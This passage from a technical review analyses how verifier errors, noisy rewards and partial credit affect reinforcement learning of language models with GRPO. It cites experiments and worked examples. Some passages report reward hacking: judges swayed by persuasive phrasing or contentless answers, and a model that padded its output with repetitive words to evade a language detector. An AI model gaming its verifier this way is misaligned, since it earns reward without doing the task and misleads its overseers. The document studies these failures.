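A language-model judge reads an answer, usually alongside a reference answer, and gives a verdict. A learned reward model gives a numerical score, which becomes a verdict once someone sets a threshold. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tested three reward models this way. They took correct solutions and introduced errors into half of them by changing numbers in the mathematics and adding bugs to the code. The table shows their results beside the MATH-500 figures from Gupta and Joshi. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

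| Verifier | Task | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

RM-Mistral-7B accepts too many wrong solutions, as learned graders are reputed to do, but AceMath-7B-RM rejects too many correct ones. The threshold may partly explain this, since raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The artificial errors may also matter, because a model's own mistake can be more convincing than a correct solution with one number changed. The samples were also fairly small, with 747 solutions of each kind, so the two GSM8K estimates of J could be off by about 0.11 at 95% confidence.

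Human labels are a firmer standard. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 2,000 answers, half of them correct, each labelled by at least two people. GPT-4o judged 93.15% of them correctly, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B 60.95%. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Annotators found 709 of these wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%. Yan and colleagues also observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. The harder set is unusual by design, but it shows that a verifier can be accurate on typical answers and nearly useless on disputed ones.

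The same judges sometimes reject correct answers, for example when a list of values is in a different order from the reference answer. They also depend heavily on having that reference. When Yan and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the ordinary set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, which suggests that judges will be less reliable in domains where nobody has written reference answers.

Some judges accept responses with no real content, and Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer. A later section covers what happens when a model finds such a weakness during training, as well as judges that score medical and scientific answers against a rubric.

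### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a set of rules, a test suite or a model. An answer checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, because few match its stored form by accident, but it can easily reject a correct answer that is written differently. Valid tests pass every correct program, but they also pass any wrong program that fails only on untested inputs. A model acting as a judge can be influenced by an answer's wording, and El Mansouri and colleagues note that persuasive phrases alone can lead a judge to accept a wrong solution.

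Who writes the check matters because this reasoning assumes that the check is valid. If a model writes a test without running it on a working solution, the test may require behaviour that no correct program has, and the suite will then reject correct programs. Most of the tests in Rajan's repair experiment had this fault. Mistakes in a formal statement have a similar effect on proof checkers, which are covered in their own section.

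### From mathematics to science

Huang and colleagues ran the same three checkers on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from fields such as physics and finance. Precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall fell to 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct answers. The answers in this set are more varied and less structured than those in mathematics, and fixed rules handle words and units poorly. For example, a checker needs a rule for converting units to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

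Recall this low can leave the model little to learn from. If two outputs in a group of eight are correct and the checker's errors are independent, a checker with a recall of 0.93 rejects both correct outputs in about 0.5% of such groups, while one with a recall of 0.47 rejects both in 28%. When the checker also rejects the six wrong outputs, the model learns nothing from the group. The real figure is probably higher than 28%, because Gupta and Joshi report that a checker's failures within a group tend to occur together.

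Even the mathematics figures may make verifiers look more accurate than they are. Xu, Li and colleagues point out that researchers often drop problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. Such problems may make up most of the work in a specialised domain.

### Rates change with the model

An audit of a verifier on one set of outputs may not hold once training changes the outputs. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers had lower recall on answers from stronger models. They attribute this to the rules misjudging answers to complex questions that only strong models can solve.

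False acceptance rates can shift much further. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports tests of model judges on answers from generators of different strength. Gupta and Joshi report that, for a judge working without a reference answer, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the generator got stronger. The trend held when the researchers changed the judge's prompt. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. A judge that passes an audit on a weak model's answers could therefore do badly once training has made the model stronger.

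These comparisons are between different models, though, and a single model may not change in the same way as it trains. Xu, Li and colleagues followed two models through training on hard mathematics problems. By the end, 46.7% of prompts for one model and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false rejection. They suggest that the models were trying new answer formats. These percentages are running totals, which can only go up, so they aren't evidence that the error rate rose. On average, about 20% of outputs at each step were false rejections.

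In Zhang's experiment, the rate of false acceptances stayed flat for two models and fell for the third over 400 training steps. The untrained models were already writing the same wrong programs. All three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Rajan's results suggest that a more capable model might do more damage, since the share of tasks with a known bad patch rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when only the attacker changed.

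## Random errors and correct outputs marked wrong

Random errors are the simplest kind to analyse. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. All wrong outputs are then equally likely to be accepted, so the model can't learn a trick for getting them accepted. Few real verifiers make errors this way, but most experiments on noisy rewards use random errors because researchers create the noise by flipping verdicts at random.

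### What random errors do to the learning signal

Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Write a for the false-acceptance rate and b for the false-rejection rate. A wrong output earns a reward of 1 with probability a, and a correct one with probability 1 − b, so the expected reward is

$$E[r \mid c] = a + (1 - a - b)\,c = a + Jc$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share c̄ of the group is correct, that mean is a + Jc̄ on average, which leaves

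$$E[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(c_i - \bar c)$$

The term a cancels because it raises every output's expected reward by the same amount. The remaining signal is that of an exact reward, multiplied by J.

Take a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of correct ones, so that J is 0.6, and a model that is right 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct and the verifier accepts 35 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 27% of the rewarded outputs (35 of 130) are correct. The mean reward is 0.13, which gives these pushes before any division by the standard deviation:

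| Outputs | Number | Push on each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 35 | +0.87 | +30.45 |
| Correct, rejected | 15 | −0.13 | −1.95 |
| Wrong, accepted | 95 | +0.87 | +82.65 |
| Wrong, rejected | 855 | −0.13 | −111.15 |

Correct outputs gain 28.5 in total and wrong outputs lose 28.5. Training reinforces 95 wrong outputs, but nothing distinguishes them from the 855 it discourages, so the verifier will reject similar outputs nine times out of ten. Only 27% of the accepted outputs are correct, but this is higher than the 5% among all the model's outputs. The share of correct outputs is higher among accepted outputs whenever J is above zero.

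This argument relies on averaging over many groups. If the model in the example samples eight outputs per prompt, 56% of the groups that produce any update contain no correct output. The updates from these groups move probability from some wrong answers to others, and they cancel out only in the long run.

Gupta and Joshi note that dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the signal again. In this example, with groups of eight, correct outputs have an average advantage 1.35 higher than wrong ones, compared with 2.47 under an exact reward. The signal therefore has 55% of its full strength, slightly less than expected from J, and only 39% in very large groups.

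### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this signal leads over a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly, η the learning rate, and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

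Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether the error probability rises or falls. If J is positive, the error probability falls towards 0. If J is zero, it stays the same apart from random drift. If J is negative, the verifier favours wrong answers and the error probability rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

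That conclusion does not hold if the model never gets a prompt right, because training then has no correct output to reinforce and p stays at 1. It also does not hold if training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference copy. The model then settles at an error rate above zero that depends on J, so a noisier verifier gives a worse final model however long training lasts. Real runs also stop after a fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty of this kind, and no clipping.

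To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suites' verdicts as correct and flipped them at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting, with eight outputs per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the reference copy. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

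| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory at every level of J. The runs were too short to test the claim that noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues remain agnostic about it. They also suggest that the near-total failure at J = −0.1 may have a second cause. A failing model may write longer outputs, and the software gives zero to any output it cuts off, which adds false rejections and lowers J further.

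### Which error costs more

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear. But under their own formulas, those errors disappear faster when there are no false rejections, which would favour the verifier that did worse.

The factor J/σ gives a better explanation. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong outputs rewards about 74% of all outputs. Most of the variation in reward is then unrelated to correctness, and dividing by σ shrinks the part that is related. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct outputs rewards fewer than 4% of all outputs, and all of those are correct. In groups of eight, correct outputs have a higher average advantage than wrong ones, by 0.75 with the rejecting verifier and 0.60 with the accepting one.

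The same calculation gives the opposite result for a model that is usually right. At an accuracy of 87.2%, the two figures swap exactly, and false rejections become the more harmful error. The result reverses at an accuracy of 50%.

This may help to explain a result that seems to contradict Rad and colleagues. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They found that accuracy fell faster with false rejections than with false acceptances. These problems are much easier than the Python problems on which Rad's model started at 12.8%, so the models may have spent more of their training above 50%.

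Mitsuhashi and colleagues also dispute the idea that more computing can make up for a noisy verifier. When they sampled more outputs per prompt, the accuracy gap persisted and returns diminished sharply. This is strong evidence against using more samples as a remedy, but weaker evidence against the theory, which is about the number of updates. Extra samples make each update more precise without adding updates.

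Other experiments don't consistently show which error is more harmful either. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8 with 10% false rejections and 46.8 with 10% false acceptances. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimals, on problems where both started at about 20% accuracy. Clean training took Qwen3-1.7B to 85.6% and OLMo3-7B to 93.5%. When the verifier rejected half of all correct answers at random, Qwen reached 84.1% and OLMo 80.0%. When it accepted half of all wrong answers instead, Qwen reached 82.2% and OLMo 87.4%. The more harmful error differed between the two models on the same task, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

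### How much noise training can tolerate

Several studies have found that models learn well from very noisy verdicts. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. Flipping a share p of verdicts gives J = 1 − 2p, so J was 0.2 in that run. When half of the questions were flipped, J was zero and the model did not learn.

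However, J does not predict every outcome. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4. Pretraining may explain this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models under noisy rewards and other weak training signals, and attributes much of the difference between them to the extra trillion tokens of mathematics in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama behaved much more like Qwen in reinforcement learning.

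At a smaller scale, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 10% of rewards had no measurable effect on a model with about a billion parameters trained on GSM8K. Two runs with flipped rewards reached 91% and 106% of the result with exact rewards. With the same noise, a method that picks the top-scoring option lost 43% of its possible gain, because a single error can decide which option scores highest. GRPO cancels the average effect of the flips, as the paper argues, because its advantages don't change when every reward is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount. But flips also add random spread to the rewards, and as the worked example showed, this can remove nearly half of the signal when correct outputs are rare.

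Whether errors affect single outputs or whole groups also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on MBPP, a set of small Python tasks, and measured the share of tests passed on 90 validation problems. They first flipped all the verdicts in a group together, drawing new random flips each time a prompt came up. For Qwen3 8B, the score was 0.890 without flips. Flipping up to 20% of groups lowered it by no more than one percentage point on average, and flipping 30% lowered it by two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

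Flipping 10% of outputs individually lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of groups whole lowered it only to 0.891. The advantage formula suggests why. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so with 10% flips the average signal is still 80% of the clean one. If all the outputs in a group are wrong, flipping them together gives them all the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. Individual flips can mark one wrong output in such a group as correct and give it a large positive advantage. With eight wrong outputs and a flip rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one is marked correct.

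Plesner and colleagues say their noise differs from a persistent blind spot, where the verifier makes the same mistake every time. They also tested unequal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but say this test can't show which error is worse.

A follow-up by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, replaced the artificial noise with real model judges, which scored medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. It used three stronger judge models as the reference, both to measure how closely each training judge agreed with them and to score the trained models. Training judges that agreed more with the reference did not reliably produce better models. On one set of medical questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge, but 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, which agreed more with the reference judges. Training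 with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B gave 0.45. Averaged over all the tasks, training with Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best judge in each comparison, and its grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading by the reference judges would.

These results support using cheap judges, provided they are reasonably reliable. Qwen3 1.7B scored well below its untrained level after training with LFM2 24B, the least reliable judge discussed. The study doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, and if the training judge and the reference judges share a bias, it can't be detected from the final scores.

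### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of noise. They gave the verifier wrong reference answers rather than flipping its verdicts. The wrong answers were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained.

An earlier group had built the set of wrong answers and reported that training on it came within 5% of training on clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. They rechecked the whole set using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems. Some of the removed answers were valid alternatives to the reference answer, and others were the reference answer in a different form.

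When only wrong labels were left, the trained model scored 9.0 points lower than with clean training on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME, a set of harder competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The gap from clean training grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over the benchmarks. The model also solved fewer problems than it had before training when allowed several attempts.

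Errors caused by a wrong reference answer depend on the prompt and repeat on every pass through the data, so the theory of random errors doesn't apply to them. A random flip is usually not repeated the next time the prompt comes up. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, and the reference answer is that mistake. The verifier then rejects every correct output and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, so J for that prompt is −0.57. If one problem in ten is like this and the verifier is exact on the rest, J still averages 0.84, but training reinforces the mistake on every affected problem.

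The model can also match wrong labels of this kind easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, and the variety of its outputs shrank faster. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop. They also tried random integers as reference answers, which a model would match only by accident. So few outputs are accepted that J is close to zero and the theory predicts little change, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This may be because an accidental match is usually the only accepted output in its group, so it gets the largest advantage available.

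The effect also occurs with human errors in real datasets. Zhu and Kang took 600 text-to-SQL training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained errors. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Methods that adjust the update for known error rates, covered in the section on repairing rewards, did not reliably close the gap.

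### When a verifier rejects a whole class of correct answers

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic false rejections, which depend on a feature of the output. In one experiment, the verifier rejected any correct answer containing the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula, a mark both models often used. This barely affected the final result. Qwen reached 85.2%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier, and OLMo reached 93.0%, compared with 93.5%. The models first stopped using the mark and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

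This rule harmed OLMo far less than randomly rejecting half of all correct answers, which had left it at 80.0%. A model can learn to avoid systematic false rejections but not random ones. The harm from systematic rejection is not always so small, though. OLMo reached only 84.6% when the verifier instead rejected correct answers that lacked the mark.

A more extreme verifier rejected every answer written in English. At the start it rejected nearly all correct answers, but both models learned after a long delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that stopped the language detector from classifying its answers as English. The verifier never accepted a wrong sum, so the models still had to get the arithmetic right to earn a reward. Systematic false acceptances had much worse effects in the same study, as a later section describes.

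Both models escaped because they sometimes, by chance, wrote the correct answer in another form that the verifier accepted. If no such form exists, the verifier rejects every correct answer to the prompt, and the model can't learn the task from that prompt. Egashira and colleagues make this point about a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject area, where training can at best plateau.

More commonly, the verifier accepts some correct answers to a prompt and rejects others. Training then discourages the rejected answers as much as wrong ones, as with "1/2" and "0.5" earlier. The loss is greater when the answers differ in method, not just notation. If the verifier accepts only the standard method, the model may reach a perfect score but lose an unusual, valid method it used to have. This matters if the unusual method is safer, needs fewer resources, or is the only one that works on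 some later problem.

A model trained with a verifier that rejects some correct outputs may stop producing them, and this can be hard to undo. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, GRPO concentrates on whichever correct approach starts out most common, even with an exact verifier, and training can't bring back an approach whose probability has reached zero. Correcting the verifier afterwards would not help if the model no longer produces the outputs it wrongly rejected.

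Unusual expert answers are especially likely to be wrongly rejected, because a verifier accepts only the kinds of answer its author anticipated. Zhu and Kang found that for 9.0% of the problems in their noisy set, the reference listed only some of the valid answers. Specialists also often have to answer in ordinary language, which was the main cause of false rejections in the audit by Xu, Li and colleagues. Rejecting rare answers has little effect on measured error rates. If an unusual valid approach makes up 2% of a model's correct outputs and the verifier always rejects it, J falls by only 0.02.

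The experiments so far don't measure this loss directly. Each arithmetic problem has one right answer, so Egashira's verifiers could wrongly reject an answer because of how it was written, but not because it was a different correct solution. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where Gupta and Joshi report that a model averaged 51.82 when trained with an ordinary rule checker and 54.46 when a small second model rechecked the answers the rule checker had rejected.

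### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

If a reward is random and unrelated to the answer, J is zero and the model should not improve. But in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In a review of the dispute that followed, Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

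Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random increases and decreases may then fail to cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

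Another explanation is that the model's training data already included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Wu and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.80%. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third paper, *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and that random rewards can improve any sufficiently strong model, including some outside the Qwen family.

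Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also partly compatible, since a model that has memorised many answers may need only a small push towards its existing behaviour to produce them. The contaminated labels that Zhu and Kang found don't settle the question, because they affect a separate result from the same work, in which the reward was based on wrong answers rather than chance.

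The dispute also affects how to read the studies of noise tolerance, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a good result under heavy noise may have little to do with the verifier. A run at J = 0 is a useful control. Rad and colleagues' control run gained only 0.6 points on Python problems. In Lv and colleagues' control run, which flipped the rewards for half of the questions, the model did not learn, so the high score at 40% flips probably did depend on the small amount of information left in the reward.

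## What partial credit teaches

A model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every output in a group fails, because equal rewards give zero advantages. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight contain no correct output. At 1% the figure is 92%, and at 0.1% it is over 99%. A general model may well start with success rates this low in a specialised domain, and most of its training samples are then wasted. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward also gives partial credit, for example for passing some of the tests, so failed outputs can receive different scores.

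### Eight failures, with and without partial credit

Suppose eight programs all fail a suite of four tests. Five pass none of the tests, two pass one, and one passes two. The table gives their advantages under GRPO.

| Tests passed | Programs | Advantage, pass or fail | Advantage, share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 0 | +2.12 |

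The model now has a training signal, but every program that training reinforces is wrong. The highest-scoring wrong program gets a larger advantage than the +1.73 that each correct output received in the earlier example, where two of eight outputs were correct. Shrinking the partial credit doesn't help, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

Partial credit helps when the programs it reinforces lead to correct ones. If the highest-scoring failed program has the right algorithm but mishandles empty lists, later samples may include a version that handles them. If it always returns 0, and 0 happens to be the answer to two of the tests, training mostly makes that useless program more common.

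### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses this choice in a simplified model of training. There is one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing it, and a logit, which measures how well those features match the model's weights. A higher logit means a higher probability. Training follows the exact slope of the average reward in tiny steps, so sampling plays no part. If no two outputs share features, and all feature vectors have length 1, the logit of output y changes at the rate

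$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and V is the model's average reward. An output gains when its reward is above average, and it gains faster the more often the model already writes it. The paper uses this to sort reward errors by their effect:

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An output gets a wrong score | the score is below the model's starting average, and the output is not the best one | usually harmless |
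| An output gets a wrong score | the model almost never writes it | harmless |
| A bad output scores above the best one | none | can cause reward hacking |
| A bad output gets a middling score | the model writes it much more often than the best output | can stall training |
| A mediocre output gets a low score | the model writes it much more often than the best output | can speed training up |

The result for rare outputs is weaker than it looks. It limits how far a model trained with the wrong scores can drift from one trained with the right scores, but the starting probability it allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1, a scoring error of 1 and one unit of training time, the starting probability must be below about one in a million for the bound to keep the two models within one percentage point of each other.

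A numerical example illustrates the last two rows of the table. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 0.05, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.5, and everything else has reward −1. The average reward is then 0. The best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Soon the model writes little except the mediocre output, and the average reward approaches 0.8. Progress then nearly stops, because the mediocre output is no longer better than average and the best one is too rare for its higher reward to have much effect.

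If the reward function now mistakenly scores the mediocre output −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best output's logit then rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre output's logit falls at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so training moves directly towards the best output.

The paper proves that the time lost to a stall can grow without limit as q, the starting probability of the best output, shrinks. Training on the true reward takes at least a time proportional to q^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre output marked down takes at most a time proportional to 1/q. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly, only about tripling when the best output becomes a million times rarer.

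On a pass-or-fail task, the true reward of a half-right output is 0. Giving it partial credit, such as 0.5, can stall training around similar outputs.

This changes when outputs share features, because reinforcing one output then also changes the probability of the others. If the mediocre output's features point away from the best one's, the stall lasts longer, and in some cases training never escapes it. If the two are similar enough, making the mediocre output more likely also makes the best one more likely, and lowering the mediocre output's reward can stop the model from ever reaching the best one. A test suite gives the same score to the program with the empty-list bug and the program that always returns 0, although probably only the first resembles the correct program in this way.

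### Learning two instructions at once

The paper tests this on real models by adding two instructions to ordinary prompts, such as to start the response with a verb. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the strict reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When Qwen3-1.7B found one instruction much easier at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the strict reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

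However, the strict reward was unreliable. Even in the setting where it did better, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both even though one started out much easier, while the strict reward failed because the model almost never followed both by chance. The paper cites a remedy from Sun and colleagues, who trained with partial credit first and then switched to the strict reward. This worked better than using the strict reward throughout when fully correct outputs were very rare at the start.

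A second set of experiments shows how much a reward model's effect depends on the language model being trained. Four language models were each trained with each of 13 learned reward models, and a separate reward model served as the true reward. Internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gain for OLMo-2-1B but was the only reward model that made Llama-3.2-1B worse. Reward models are usually measured by how often they rank the better answer first. A revised measure, which doesn't count ranking mistakes among answers that score below the model's average, usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

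### Five rewards for code

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards for writing Python:

- **Format:** 1 if a program can extract code from the answer.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code's text and structure match a reference solution.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely bugs and poor style without running the code.
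- **Execution:** the share of tests passed.

The execution reward is itself partial credit, so the study has no strict pass-or-fail reward to compare with.

Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 1,438 hard problems. Two write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. The table shows each model's average score across five benchmarks, in percent.

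| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking as a faster alternative to running tests, which roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models. The averages support this recommendation for the diffusion models. For Seed-Coder the differences are too small to mean much, and for Qwen2.5-Coder static checking did worse than no training.

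There was only one run per setting, and one result suggests that a gap of a few points may mean little. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, training with the execution reward on hard problems raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 88.4% to 91.5%. Training with the format reward on easy problems also raised it to 91.5%, although that reward checks only whether code can be extracted, not whether it works.

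DiffuCoder's average fell from 53.9 to 45.0 under the syntax reward, a result that is harder to dismiss. All correct Python code parses, so the syntax reward checks a necessary condition for correctness, like the compiler reward in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

Adding rewards together also hurt DiffuCoder. Its HumanEval score was 65.2% before training, 62.2% after training with the format reward alone, 59.1% with execution alone and 47.6% with their sum. Introducing format, syntax, static checking and execution one after another worked better. When the model had to average 0.8 on each reward before moving to the next, it finished at 64.6%, just below its score before training.

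### The same diagram for every input

A business process model is a diagram of the steps, decisions and participants in a piece of work, such as approving a loan. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to produce these diagrams from written descriptions. Their reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. The syntactic score covers 16 rules of the notation, the pragmatic score uses 15 measures of how simple the diagram is, and the semantic score measures similarity to a reference diagram. An output that doesn't form a valid diagram gets a fixed reward of −1 or 0 instead. They tested both models with and without prior supervised fine-tuning, with six versions of the reward, and with and without an enforced output format, for a total of 48 configurations.

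Changing the reward for invalid output from −1 to 0 caused the fine-tuned Qwen model to produce nearly the same simple structure for every description.

| Reward for invalid output | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid outputs (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

Without the penalty, the standard deviation of the syntactic score across all test descriptions was only 0.002. The repeated structure satisfied about 12 of the 16 rules and was simple enough to score very well on the pragmatic measures.

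The model looks more like it got stuck on a mediocre output that is easy to produce than like it was reward hacking, the comparison Rombach and colleagues make. The repeated diagram did not earn the most reward available. With equal weights, valid outputs averaged 0.754 without the penalty and 0.793 with it. Even with invalid outputs counted as 0, the model trained with the penalty scores higher, at 0.762 against 0.746.

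The paper suggests that the penalty preserved variety by forcing the model to stay valid across many different descriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the last column, since the model without the penalty produced valid diagrams slightly more often. Another possible explanation comes from the advantage formula. Take a group of four in which three diagrams score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and the fourth is invalid. Changing the penalty from 0 to −1 barely alters the invalid output's advantage (from −1.72 to −1.73), but it cuts the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams from 0.31 to 0.13. The penalty may therefore have slowed the model's drift towards whichever valid diagrams most easily scored well.

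The study trained each configuration only once, but two of its six rewards are mathematically identical and differ only in their code, so comparing their results gives some indication of how much runs vary. For Llama without prior fine-tuning, these two rewards led to syntactic scores of 0.839 and 0.664, a bigger difference than the penalty made for Qwen. For Qwen, the identical rewards' results differed by at most 0.02. Removing the penalty also lowered Qwen's syntactic score when it had no prior fine-tuning, from 0.875 to 0.784, so the penalty's effect on Qwen is probably real. The finding that extra weight on syntax lowered Llama's syntactic score from 0.926 to 0.662 is less certain.

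### Keeping the exact check in charge

One way to limit the damage from partial credit is to let it rank only outputs that have the same verdict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A rule-based checker accepts or rejects each answer, and a learned reward model scores it. HERO rescales those scores separately among the accepted and the rejected answers to a number s between 0 and 1. The reward is then

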